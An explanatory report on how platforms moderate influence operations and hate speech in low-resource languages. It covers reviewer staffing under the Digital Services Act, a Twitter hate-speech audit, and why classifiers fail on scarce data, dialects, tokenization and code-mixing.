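# Influence operations in languages that platforms moderate poorly

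## Influence operations, content moderation and low-resource languages

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what a public believes or does while hiding who is behind it or how it works. States, hired firms and private individuals all run them. Much of this activity takes place on social media, where platforms use software and human reviewers to find and remove harmful material. The moderation gap is the difference between languages in how well a platform finds and acts on harmful posts. It affects languages that hundreds of millions of people speak in Africa, Asia and South America, as well as some small language communities in rich countries.

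Influence operations overlap with disinformation, which is false or misleading content that someone spreads deliberately. Misinformation is the same kind of content spread without intent to deceive. *Understanding and Countering Dis/Misinformation from a Multilingual and Minority Language Perspective* (Erdocia and Walsh, 2026) discusses the two together because they occur together in practice, though intent affects which legal responses a government can use. An influence operation does not need false content, because it can instead deceive people about who is promoting the content. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network that promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, and ran surveys to see whether Americans viewed him positively.

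Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bases its rule against "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" on that kind of deception. The term means accounts working together while misleading others about who they are or what they are doing. Meta removes such networks regardless of what they post or whether their operators are foreign or domestic. The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), tracks "foreign information manipulation and interference", a category that excludes purely domestic campaigns but includes manipulative conduct that is mostly legal.

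Content moderation is the rules, software and people a platform uses to find, remove, label or demote posts. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) also counts the handling of appeals and how users learn the rules as moderation.

Extremist propaganda fits the definition of an influence operation awkwardly, since a militant group that posts a video under its own flag does not hide who made it. It still belongs here because such groups work through networks of accounts and try to rebuild them after removal. Meta took down about 9,000 accounts and other assets of one terrorist organisation that was attempting a return. The boundary is also unclear for states. Tech Policy Press' *Old Meets New in Online Influence* gives the example of RT, an openly branded Russian broadcaster that the US government has accused of covert influence work. Extremist material matters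 here mainly because of how platforms catch it. Meta says that most of its action against terrorist groups comes from routine enforcement against content, which requires a person or a program to understand the post. Investigators can expose a covert network from the behaviour of its accounts, sometimes without reading the posts. So if weak moderation in a language helps anyone, groups that post openly in that language should be among the first to benefit.

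### One post, from upload to appeal

In December 2023 a Facebook user in Nigeria posted a video of two frightened, bleeding men. Bystanders question them in Igbo, one of the country's major languages. One man gives his name and says, apparently under duress, that he was beaten for having sex with another man. An English caption mocked them. Nigeria criminalises same-sex relationships, so the video put both men in danger. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, describes the post's history in unusual detail in its ruling *Homophobic Violence in West Africa*.

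Software checks every post first, and the Igbo video passed this check. A classifier, a program that scores how likely a post is to break a rule, decides the clear cases, which Meta says are the majority. People review the rest. Language affects even the software check, because a classifier learns from examples and has had few in many languages.

By February 2024, 92 people had filed 112 reports. Meta's software settles some reports without human review. The others join a queue, which Meta ranks by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Meta can measure spread in any language, but severity and likelihood depend on what the post means, so a post in a language that the software handles badly may well score too low and wait.

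Automation then routes each post to reviewers with the right language expertise, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. Meta says it reviews content in over 50 languages, and that some categories, such as adult nudity, don't require a reviewer who knows a particular language. Igbo has tens of millions of speakers, but Meta does not support it for large-scale review, and told the Board that demand for moderation in it was low. Posts in unsupported languages are supposed to go to "language-agnostic" reviewers, who work from machine translations. But the Igbo video in this case had an English caption, so the software labelled the whole post English and sent it to English-speaking reviewers. When the Board asked about the case, Meta first identified the spoken language as Swahili. Such mislabelling could also make demand for Igbo moderation look lower than it is if Meta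 measures demand by detected language, because an Igbo video with an English caption would count as English.

Two reviewers found no violation. Reviewers have to understand the rule as well as the post, and the rule has often been translated from another language. Former Quechua moderators told Elswah and colleagues about policies that had been translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some harmful Quechua posts stayed up because their words had no Spanish equivalent, so the moderators had no clear violation to act on. In the Tamil case, moderators judged machine translations into English without knowing which language the posts were written in.

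But language only partly explains the failure in Nigeria. The English caption called the men gay and mocked their situation, which alone broke several of Meta's rules, so a reviewer who knew no Igbo could have removed the video. Meta said its reviewers considered only its rule on claims about a private person's sexual orientation, which applies only when the person shown in the post reports it.

One user appealed, and a third reviewer agreed with the first two. An internal appeal offers little protection if the post keeps the wrong language label. The user then appealed to the Board. Meta removed the video only after the Board raised the case, in May 2024, when the video had more than 3.6 million views. Meta did not penalize the poster because it does not issue its standard strikes for violations more than 90 days old. The Board also found copies of the video, and Meta added it to a bank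 that automatically matches and removes re-uploads.

Platforms use reviewers' decisions to train their moderation software, so reviewers' mistakes end up in the training data. Languages with few reviewers also have few training examples.

Meta is now changing this sequence. In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that newer AI systems would take on more of the work, in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and that it would rely less on the outside firms that supply reviewers. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes tools built on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can write, translate and classify it. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says the company will switch only where the new systems have consistently beaten the old ones in tests. A model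 that could follow both the English caption and the Igbo speech would not need the routing step that failed in Nigeria. But the 98% figure measures the share of people online whose languages are covered, not the number of languages or how accurate the systems are in each.

### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled examples for training software, however many people speak it. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviews 150 papers and finds no agreed definition of the term. Some researchers mean a lack of data, while others mean a lack of experts, basic software, political standing, or any say for speakers over what gets built. The number of speakers is a poor predictor of digital support. Cherokee, with around 2,000 speakers, ranks higher than Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, which has about 50,000.

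*Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) lists research that applied the label "low-resourced" to Bengali, with 228 million speakers, and Arabic, with 422 million. It argues that text exists in languages of that size and that researchers should collect it. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) reaches a compatible view from the wording, arguing that "low-resourced" describes a changeable state with outside causes rather than a permanent property of the language. If that is right, a platform can move a language out of the category by spending money on it. Elswah and colleagues argue that companies' priorities, and their view of what users are worth to them, largely decide which languages get that money.

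Irish and Kiswahili are both under-resourced. Irish is the first official language of Ireland under its constitution and an official language of the EU, but Erdocia and Walsh find it marginal in training datasets, moderation systems and detection tools. Kiswahili has no official standing in Europe but has about 80 million speakers. Maghrebi Arabic, the group of spoken dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, has about 100 million. Virtually all Irish speakers also read English, so an influence campaign can reach them in English, whereas the Kiswahili and Maghrebi audiences are big enough to be worth addressing in their own languages. Moderation of Maghrebi Arabic can be poor even on platforms that support Arabic. A platform may employ many Arabic moderators and still assign a Tunisian moderator posts from the Gulf, in a dialect that he or she knows less well.

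A diaspora language, such as Polish in Ireland, has many speakers elsewhere but few in the country where people are reading it. A platform may moderate Polish competently without anyone in Ireland monitoring what Polish speakers there read. *The Journal*, an Irish news site with a fact-checking unit, found that many first-generation Polish residents used English-language media only for practical purposes and had little awareness of Irish fact-checkers. It translated explanatory articles into Polish and distributed them through Polish Saturday schools until the project's funding ended. Ireland's public-information duties cover Irish but no immigrant language, however many people speak it.

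Influence campaigns have targeted such communities. Before Armenia's parliamentary elections of June 2026, a network targeted voters in Armenia and the Armenian diaspora in Germany, France and the United States. Meta attributes the network to ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by the Moscow city government. One of the network's personas, probably AI-generated, was "Ani", aged 25, who claimed to split her time between Berlin and Yerevan.

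### Two opposite errors

Weak moderation leaves harmful posts up and takes harmless posts down. Precision and recall measure these errors separately. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful posts that are flagged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are harmful, and a classifier flags 80 posts, 40 of which are harmful. Precision is 50% and recall is 40%. If the platform removes everything flagged, 60 harmful posts stay up and 40 harmless ones are removed. A stricter setting would catch more of the harmful posts but also remove more harmless ones, and a laxer setting would do the reverse. Reducing both errors requires a better classifier or better review.

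Elswah and colleagues surveyed 562 frequent social media users, and 41% said that a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. The share was 58% in the Tamil group, 42% for Quechua, 41% for Maghrebi Arabic and 22% for Kiswahili. These figures are self-reported, and some of the removals were presumably correct. The survey had no English-speaking comparison group, so it is not evidence that these languages fare worse than English.

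Wrongful removal can also help an influence campaign. In the Maghreb and East Africa, Elswah and colleagues found users who organised mass reporting, in which many people report the same page at once until the platform takes it down. Some do this to remove abuse that the platform has ignored, and others to silence an opponent. A reviewer who cannot read the page will struggle to distinguish between the two.

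### Three claims and the evidence for them

Discussions of this subject often run together three claims:

1. Moderation is weaker in a particular language.
2. Harmful campaigns run in that language.
3. Operators chose the language because moderation in it is weaker.

None of them follows from the others, and each needs its own evidence.

To show that a platform moderates one language less well than another, a researcher needs to compare the share of similar harmful posts that it caught in each. Counts of removed posts are not enough, because they leave out the harmful posts that nobody flagged. The number of reviewers for each language is useful but indirect evidence. A case like the Nigerian video shows how a failure happens, but not how often the same thing happens in English. Platforms have the data that would settle the question. The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires large platforms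 to assess risks and report on their moderation. They publish a good deal under it, but specialists at a workshop held by Erdocia and Walsh said that the risk assessments rarely break results down by language.

It is easier to establish that campaigns run in a language. Researchers need identified accounts or sites, posts in the language, and evidence of coordination or of a hidden operator. They can infer little about moderation from this evidence, since operators are also active in languages that platforms moderate well. For example, Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian operation that Meta tracks, has mainly targeted Germany, France and Israel.

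The claim that operators choose languages because platforms moderate them poorly is the hardest to support, because there are simpler explanations. Someone who wants to sway an Armenian election will write in Armenian however well Meta moderates it. Translation software is another explanation. The pro-Russian Pravda network publishes in dozens of languages and has set up an Irish-language news site, which Erdocia and Walsh take as a sign that adding even a very small language now costs almost nothing. If an operator adds every language it can, its use of a particular one is not evidence that it was seeking weak moderation. Good evidence of motive would be internal documents or messages in which operators discuss moderation, or a campaign that changes language after a platform tightens enforcement, with no new audience to explain the change.

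There is evidence that some ordinary users deliberately take advantage of weak moderation. Some Quechua speakers told Elswah and colleagues that they posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often didn't moderate Quechua. Some campaign operators have probably done the same, but that is a guess until somebody documents a case.

If operators seek out poorly moderated languages, better moderation in one of them should push some campaigns elsewhere. If operators instead use whatever languages their audiences speak, better moderation will protect those audiences, but the campaigns will continue.

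### Why the count of campaigns runs low

Most of what is known about influence operations comes from reports by the organizations that take them down or track them. Since it began reporting in 2017, Meta has recorded operations targeting at least 135 countries, most often the United States, followed by Ukraine and France. The EEAS recorded 540 incidents in 2025, aimed most often at Ukraine, France, Moldova and Germany. These rankings reflect where investigators look as well as where operators aim. The EEAS says that it does not cover all regions or languages and that its data show only a limited portion of the activity.

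The number of campaigns reported in a language depends on how many exist and what share of them investigators detect. If investigators find 80% of 10 campaigns in a closely watched language and 10% of 40 in a neglected one, reports will show eight in the first and four in the second, even though the second has four times as many. For the same reason, a rising count may mean only that investigators have started looking.

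Investigators often find influence operations through a tip or an existing suspicion. Meta found one of the Russian networks in its 2026 report after OpenAI shared information, and several others through its own investigations. Fact-checkers at *The Journal* and a colleague at Ireland's branch of a European monitoring network found Pravda's Irish site through informal contacts, because no system existed to detect it. Published reports also tend to list countries rather than languages. Meta names five African countries, including Nigeria and Ethiopia, as targets of one Iranian network, but does not say whether the posts were in English, Hausa, Amharic or another language.

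Even though campaigns are undercounted, some unmonitored languages may have few of them. Erdocia and Walsh think that disinformation in Ireland is more often about Irish than in Irish, and that fabricated stories about Irish-speaking districts are spread to inflame disputes over identity. They may be right, but nobody has systematically measured what circulates in Irish, and the few known cases don't show whether there are many more.

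## How platforms divide human reviewers among languages

Until 2023, outsiders had almost no figures on how many reviewers worked in each language. The most quoted figure, then and now, came from a leak. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who copied internal documents before leaving, told lawmakers in October 2021 that 87% of Facebook's spending against misinformation went to English, although about 9% of its users spoke English. The New York Times, which reported on one of the documents that month, described the split by country rather than language, with 87% of the budget for time spent classifying misinformation going to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world. The Wall Street Journal had already reported the 13% as a share of hours worked in 2020.

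The 87% figure is about six years old, and the documents behind it apparently divide the work by country, not language. Spanish posts from the United States would count toward the 87%, and English posts from Britain, India or Nigeria toward the rest. Facebook also objected that the figure left out its third-party fact-checkers, most of whom worked outside the United States. The leak is good evidence that Facebook concentrated its misinformation work on the United States in 2020, but we can infer little from it about how Meta divides reviewers among languages today.

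### Counting reviewers under EU law

The Digital Services Act ended some of this secrecy. Since autumn 2023 large platforms have had to publish the language skills of their moderators, at least for the EU's 24 official languages. *Is There a Human in the Loop?* (2024), by the Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy, a Danish government body, collected the counts that eight platforms published in April 2024. Some of them are:

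| Language | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98 | 2,334 | 17,507 | 1,570 |
| German | 223 | 837 | 352 | 61 |
| Spanish | 147 | 515 | 675 | 25 |
| Italian | 164 | 439 | 229 | 1 |
| Polish | 66 | 201 | 353 | 0 |
| Bulgarian | 20 | 43 | 19 | 0 |
| Danish | 6 | 27 | 18 | 0 |
| Irish | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maltese | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparisons between platforms are risky because each platform counts reviewers differently. YouTube includes anyone who reviewed at least ten videos in six months, while other platforms list everyone who can speak the language. A moderator who speaks three languages may be counted three times. Meta's 98 English speakers cannot be its whole English-language staff, since Elswah and colleagues put Facebook's outsourced moderators at more than 15,000 worldwide. Meta lists 39 Irish speakers and six Danish speakers, perhaps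 only because its European headquarters is in Dublin, so the difference doesn't show that it reviews Irish posts more closely than Danish ones.

Raw counts also don't account for how much content there is to review. Tonneau and colleagues corrected for this on X and YouTube in *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025), which also covers TikTok, LinkedIn, Snapchat and Meta. They averaged each platform's moderator counts from summer 2023 to autumn 2024, and assumed that an EU language missing from a platform's report had no moderators. They estimated how much people post in each language from a full day of tweets (375 million) and a random sample of about 26,000 YouTube videos. They then divided the number of moderators in each language by the amount of content and compared the result with the rate for English.

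YouTube, TikTok and Meta had at least one moderator for nearly every official EU language. X, LinkedIn and Snapchat had large gaps. About 16 million EU users of X (14%) had no moderator for their national language, according to The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*. The same was true of 8 million people on LinkedIn (16%) and 7 million on Snapchat (7%).

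Even languages that had moderators could have few relative to their volume of posts. X had 27 English-language moderators for every million English posts a day. The rate for Portuguese was 9% of the English rate, and the rates for Arabic and Spanish were each 7%, or about two moderators per million daily posts. X reported figures for its worldwide team, as DFRLab noted in *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023), so the low rates do not result from leaving out staff in Latin America or the Middle East.

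On X, only German and Bulgarian had more moderators per post than English. The Bulgarian rate depended on a single moderator. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian, but 78 times as many posts. By April 2024 X reported no Bulgarian-speaking moderators, so one departure can move a small language from the top of such a ranking to the bottom.

The worst-served languages are sometimes large ones, because one hire can give a small language a respectable ratio of reviewers to posts but barely changes the ratio for a language with millions of posts a day. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic each have hundreds of millions of speakers. X had no reviewers for Polish, which has around 40 million.

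The researchers suggest possible reasons, including advertising revenue, labour costs, uneven pressure from regulators and a policy at some platforms of hiring at least one person per language. YouTube gives most EU languages a higher rate of reviewers than English, but not Spanish or Portuguese, most of whose speakers live in Latin America. Money or regulation would explain that pattern better than the size of the language.

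These rates are an imperfect measure of protection. Nobody has shown that 27 moderators per million posts is enough, so a language with the same rate as English may still have too few. The rates also count all posts, and a larger share of posts may be harmful in some languages than in others. A separate study by Núñez-Cansado and Quintana Gómez, *Human Resource Management in Social Media Content Moderation*, also found substantial disparities between languages. But both studies depend on EU disclosures, and most platforms disclosed nothing about languages outside the EU's official list. There are no comparable counts for Tamil, Kiswahili or Igbo.

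### What happened to hateful tweets in eight languages

More reviewers should lead a platform to remove more harmful posts, but this needs testing. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) provide the best available evidence in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, an audit of Twitter (now X). They sampled 540,000 tweets from a full day in September 2022, using a collection that other researchers had saved about ten minutes after each tweet was posted. The sample included 45,000 tweets in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and 45,000 from each of four countries where English was the main language on Twitter (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya).

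Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's own policy. A hateful tweet attacked people for their race, religion, gender or a similar characteristic. An offensive tweet was abusive but didn't attack people for such a characteristic, and Twitter allowed it. Five months after the tweets appeared, the team checked which were still online.

Of the 240,000 randomly chosen tweets in the eight languages, 706 were hateful, and 80% of those were still up. The 20% that had gone overstates how much Twitter removed, because its data do not separate tweets that the platform removed from tweets that users deleted. Only 8.6% had disappeared because Twitter suspended the account. By comparison, about half of the tweets with adult content had gone, and 56% of the scams. After adjustment for other features of the tweets and accounts, hateful tweets were barely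 more likely to disappear than neutral ones. Tweets that called for violence were no more or less likely to disappear than other hateful tweets.

Removal did not closely follow staffing, which would have put English far ahead of Arabic and Spanish. The share of hateful tweets that were no longer online was 26% in English, 24% in Indonesian, 23% in Turkish, 22% in Arabic, 20% in French, 18% in Spanish, 16% in German and 9% in Portuguese. German was near the bottom, although X later reported more moderators per post for German than for English. The team also found no significant difference between languages in how much being hateful raised a tweet's chance of removal.

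This result counts against a large moderation gap between these languages, but it is weak evidence that there was none. The samples contained only 32 hateful tweets in Portuguese and 58 in English, so the test could reliably detect only differences of at least about 18 to 26 percentage points. It would probably have missed a 14-point gap in Twitter's removal rates between two languages. The country figures also come from few hateful tweets, of which 8% disappeared in Nigeria, 10% in Kenya, 15% in the United States and 19% in India.

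The 22% figure for Arabic is also misleading, because it is not evidence that anyone at Twitter was reading Arabic hate speech. Twitter suspended 27% of all the Arabic-language accounts in the sample, perhaps mostly for spam, but only 12% of those that had posted something hateful. Hateful Arabic tweets disappeared fairly often because Arabic tweets in general did.

The simplest explanation for the flat pattern is that Twitter removed very little hate speech for being hate speech in any language. If reviewers mostly do other work, differences in staffing between languages can't produce differences in how much hate speech is removed.

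### What the reported staff could have achieved

The team then simulated a better-organised system. Software scores every tweet for how hateful it seems and multiplies that by a measure of its early engagement, meaning its likes, replies, retweets and quotes. Reviewers start with the highest-scoring tweet and work down the list until their time runs out. How far they get depends on a simple formula:

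tweets reviewed per day = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day ÷ reviewers per tweet

Zhong reports in *Twitter only has about a dozen people moderating half of Europe* that X's first EU report listed 81 German-speaking moderators and 20 Spanish-speaking ones. Tonneau and colleagues assumed that each moderator checks 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, that three moderators review each tweet, and that 31% of X's moderators worked on hate speech, the share of manual decisions that X later attributed to it. On these assumptions, the German team could check about 6,700 tweets a day for hate speech and the Spanish team about 1,650. Because there were nearly ten times as many tweets in Spanish as in German, the share of German tweets that could be reviewed was almost 40 times the share of Spanish ones.

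With the staff that X reported, the simulated system prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hateful tweets across six languages, excluding Indonesian and Turkish, for which X had given no counts. English, French and German users would have seen noticeably less hate, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". About 1,000 moderators were enough for a large reduction in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many, partly because there were more tweets and partly because the software ranked them less well.

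The simulation shows a wide gap between languages, but the audit of real removals found none. One reason is that the simulated reviewers always took the worst and most popular tweets first and always judged them correctly. On the real Twitter, the hateful tweets with the most engagement were, if anything, the least likely to disappear. The number of reviewers limits how much a platform can catch in a language, but Twitter seems to have performed well below that limit, even in English.

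Twitter could have afforded to do better. Preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would require about 21,700 moderator positions and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or roughly $400 million a year. English alone would cost 1.3% of revenue, and German about $21 million. If one person reviewed each tweet instead of three, the total would fall to 2.6%. These estimates include only wages, which the team set at $20 an hour for English and adjusted to local prices for other languages, down to $4.53 for Arabic.

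The cost is manageable because a few hateful tweets get most of the attention. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets drew no engagement in their first ten minutes, and 11% of them drew 80% of the engagement. Finding 80% of all hateful tweets, including those that hardly anyone saw, would cost about twice as much.

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. They point out that the English and German costs are far below the maximum fines under British and German law. The argument is less persuasive for Arabic and Turkish, which fall outside those laws and account for much of the total cost because software detects hate in them so badly. A company that spends only what regulators can force it to spend would have little reason to pay those costs.

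The audit also covers only a single day on one platform, just before Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, though the team checked for removals after the sale. It is limited to written hate speech, so it would miss a covert campaign that avoided slurs and threats. It includes no small languages because the team chose only languages that already had a public hate-speech dataset. This excluded the languages with the least data, where moderation may well be worse.

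### One set of rules or many

Interviews with moderators and company staff suggest that it is wrong to treat a language as a single unit and its reviewers as interchangeable, as staff counts do. Elswah and colleagues conducted the interviews for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, in studies of Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, and found that companies organise review in three ways.

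Meta, X and YouTube apply nearly the same rules everywhere, apart from temporary changes for elections and crises. Moderators have only one policy to learn, and the companies say uniform rules make it easier to resist governments that want critics silenced. But the rules reflect the country where the companies wrote them. Tamil users described caste-based harassment that platforms left up because American-written policies did not list caste as a protected characteristic. A policy manager at one American company said staff considered adapting enforcement to a particular language only in a crisis or under government pressure.

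TikTok adapts some of its rules to each region. It divided the Middle East and North Africa into three zones, so it would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from the Gulf but not if it came from Tunisia. Kenyan users could post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but moderators had to remove the same content from Tanzania. An Indian company protected Periyar, a thinker revered by many in South India, from criticism in Tamil but not in other Indian languages. Local rules can catch insults that a global policy misses, but they can also silence people who challenge local customs or politicians. Moderators told researchers that they often forgot which version applied where.

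JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, serves Kiswahili speakers in several countries and assigns each moderator posts from the country they know. It relies mainly on people rather than software. Elswah and colleagues found that its users were largely satisfied. However, it has only about three million users, and matching reviewers to countries would be much harder for a platform with billions.

### Who the reviewers are

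Most reviewers work for outside contractors. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warned in 2020 that Facebook had expanded into distant markets without enough moderators who understood the local languages and cultures. In the countries that Elswah and colleagues studied, the main contractors were Teleperformance, Majorel (which Teleperformance later bought), Sama and Concentrix, with offices in Kenya, Tunisia, Morocco and Peru. The researchers could not identify any contractor for Tamil.

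Many moderators had answered advertisements for customer service or data labelling and learned only in training what the job was. Interviewers asked them little or nothing about the region they would cover. In East Africa, applicants had to pass an English test because the rules are in English and they would also review English posts from other countries. Training lasted about two weeks and used mostly Western examples, including the pages of American celebrities. It ended with a test on the rules and another on dialect, both of which moderators described as easy.

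Reviewers then had to check 700 to 1,000 items a day or lose income. Over seven working hours, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds for each item. At that speed, a reviewer has little time to look up an unfamiliar word or ask a colleague what a phrase means in another country.

### The wrong dialect, or a translation

A contractor that advertises Kiswahili moderation may employ hardly any Tanzanians, although Tanzania has the most Kiswahili speakers. To avoid visa problems, contractors mostly hire people from the country where their office is, which for Kiswahili is usually Kenya. Kenyan reviewers can read a Tanzanian post, but they may not recognise a politician's nickname or a local insult. Political campaigns depend heavily on such references, so this weakness probably matters more when reviewing them than when reviewing nudity or spam.

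Quechua raises a more basic difficulty because it is a group of languages, some of them very different. People mostly speak Quechua rather than write it, and users spell the same word in different ways. Some large companies nevertheless assume that a few Quechua speakers can cover the whole group. One of these companies hired its first moderators for indigenous languages only a few years ago, and the researchers could not find out who had handled Quechua posts before then.

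Moderators assigned to one language also spend part of their time on others. Quechua moderators received Spanish posts from across South America, and Kiswahili moderators received English posts from the United States, Britain and Canada. A published count of moderators in a language can therefore overstate how much attention that language gets.

When nobody who knows the language is available, reviewers work from machine translations, as they did with the Tamil posts described earlier. Companies had hired those moderators for their English, and policy staff who did not know a language also used translation tools. The software can turn a slur into a neutral word, which makes the post look harmless, or translate a joke literally, which may make it look like a threat. A reviewer who doesn't know the original language cannot detect either mistake.

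For *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, researchers showed people objectionable and neutral posts, in the original Mandarin and in English translation, and asked whether each broke Facebook's rules. English-speaking reviewers judged the translated posts differently from native Mandarin speakers. The problem is probably worse in languages such as Tamil and Quechua, which have far less text than Mandarin for training translation software.

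It is hard to know how common these practices are. The Tamil study, for example, used a survey of 147 social media users and 17 interviews, according to Tech Policy Press' *Lost in Translation*. This evidence is enough to show that companies reviewed some Tamil posts in translation, but not how many.

### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

Platforms have since reduced human review. Meta sharply curtailed its moderation in 2025, and TikTok put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk that year as it shifted to AI, The Media Leader reported. In 2026 Meta went further with its plan to rely less on outside contractors. Such contractors employ the people who review Kiswahili, Quechua and Maghrebi Arabic.

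The announcements do not show which languages lost reviewers, and the counts in *Language Disparities* stop in autumn 2024. Equal percentage cuts would still affect languages unequally. English can lose a tenth of its moderators and still have hundreds, but a language with one moderator loses all human review when that person leaves, and software must then make every decision. Tonneau and colleagues warn that automated moderation without human review would leave more hate online and remove more legitimate posts. The classifiers they tested performed particularly poorly in non-European languages.

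## Why automated classifiers miss harm in some languages

Developers usually build a classifier by training a language model on a large body of ordinary text, then training it further, or fine-tuning it, on posts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. A newer method skips fine-tuning. The platform gives a large language model a definition of hate speech and asks whether a post fits it. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model gets no labelled examples.

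Both methods work less well when text in a language is scarce. Both can also fail before the model runs, when other software converts what a user wrote or said into a form the model can process.

### Too little text and too few labels

A model learns little about a language that barely appears in its training text. Global Voices' *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (2026) cites a comparison of major language models in which only 42 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages appeared in any meaningful way. The models handled just four with any consistency: Amharic, Kiswahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy. Such gaps directly affect hate-speech detection. Pangea, an open multilingual model, had no Tagalog in its training text. In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on hate speech in Southeast Asian languages, and Pangea did worst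 in Tagalog, with an F1 (a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall) of 54.

Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces. Most tokenizers keep frequent strings of letters whole and break up rare ones. Common English words therefore stay intact, while words in a language with little text are cut into many short fragments, often without regard to meaning. The Quechua word *rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", has three meaningful parts: *rima-* (speak), *-nqa* (future) and *-kuma* (emphasis). A tokenizer that cuts it elsewhere hides all three from the model. This example comes from interviews with 22 specialists who build language tools or detect harmful content, reported in *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025). One of them, a Quechua linguist, got much better results with a tokenizer that follows the language's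 grammar, so this problem can be at least partly fixed without more data.

Labelled examples are often scarcer than text. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) had native speakers label tweets in 15 African languages as hateful, abusive or neutral. The dataset has 3,974 hateful tweets in Kiswahili but only 150 in Yorùbá. They fine-tuned a classifier on all 15 languages together, and its F1 score for hateful tweets was 88 in Kiswahili and 12 in Yorùbá. The number of examples doesn't fully explain the scores, though. IsiZulu had only 147 hateful tweets but an F1 score of 80, perhaps because nearly all of them attacked people for their ethnicity, while the Yorùbá tweets had more varied targets.

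Cross-lingual transfer, which means training a model on examples in one language and using it in another, can partly make up for a shortage of examples. When Muhammad's team added examples from the other 14 languages in their collection, including Moroccan Arabic, the F1 score for hateful tweets in Algerian Arabic rose from 27 to 56. The score for Yorùbá, which had no such close relative in the collection, rose only from 7 to 12.

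The people who label training examples may not understand them. One industry employee told Shahid and colleagues that a company had assigned Kenyan moderators to label Kiswahili dialects they didn't know. A Tamil researcher described "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear the burqa, which an outsider would probably label harmless. The same researcher said that hired labellers, who are usually men, label comments such as "you are my sweetheart" harmless, while women who have been harassed recognise them as part of a pattern. Even if those women labelled the examples, a classifier that scores one comment at a time could not detect the pattern.

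Researchers use ready-made tools to choose which posts to label, so the same problem carries over into new datasets. Google's Perspective API, a widely used program that scores text for toxicity, treated "dawg" as friendly, as Americans do, although the word is an insult in Kenya. Perspective doesn't support Urdu, according to *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026).

Developers also translate English examples by machine, which is cheap but unreliable. For *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to translate conversations with AI assistants, and rules for judging them, into 11 African languages. They scored the translations with software and discarded those that scored poorly, which left 98 of 388 Igbo items. They dropped Tumbuka, a language of Malawi, altogether, though the scoring software may have been bad at Tumbuka. Even a perfect translation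 gives a classifier the insults that English speakers use rather than those that circulate in Igbo.

### Word forms, dialects, scripts and speech

Tamil, Quechua and Kiswahili build long words by adding parts to a root, so one root can have thousands of forms. Many classifiers depend on software that strips a word back to its root. In Tamil, this software often reduces *mulaicchu*, a word for nipples that is common in sexual harassment, to *mulai*, "sprout", and the classifier ignores it. Large language models skip this step but still depend on a tokenizer to split text into pieces.

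Word lists also fail when a word's meaning varies by dialect. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. When Muhammad and colleagues searched for hateful Hausa tweets by keyword, most of what they found was harmless for this reason. A classifier usually learns one label per post, so if two annotators from different regions disagree about a word and both are right, the training data will include only one of their labels.

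Code-mixing, the use of two languages in one message, is normal in multilingual countries. Tamil speakers often write "Tanglish", a mixture of Tamil and English. Tamil shares many roots with Kannada and Telugu, and language-identification software confuses Tanglish with mixtures of English and those languages. If the software misidentifies the language, the post goes to the wrong tools. Kenyan protesters used the hashtag #TupataneTuesday, which joins the Kiswahili for "let's meet" to an English weekday. Software has to separate the two languages before it can split the Kiswahili part correctly. Ng and colleagues call mixing a frequent evasion tactic in Southeast Asia, but they left deliberately mixed sentences out of their tests, so their scores probably overstate how well the models perform.

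Many people also write Hindi in Latin letters. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five moderation systems on hateful Hindi sentences written this way. A keyword list with its Hindi entries in Devanagari script missed every sentence. Three guard models, which are language models built to judge whether a text is harmful, missed 72%, 77% and 40%. But an ordinary toxicity classifier missed only 19%, so software can detect most of the hate in these sentences.

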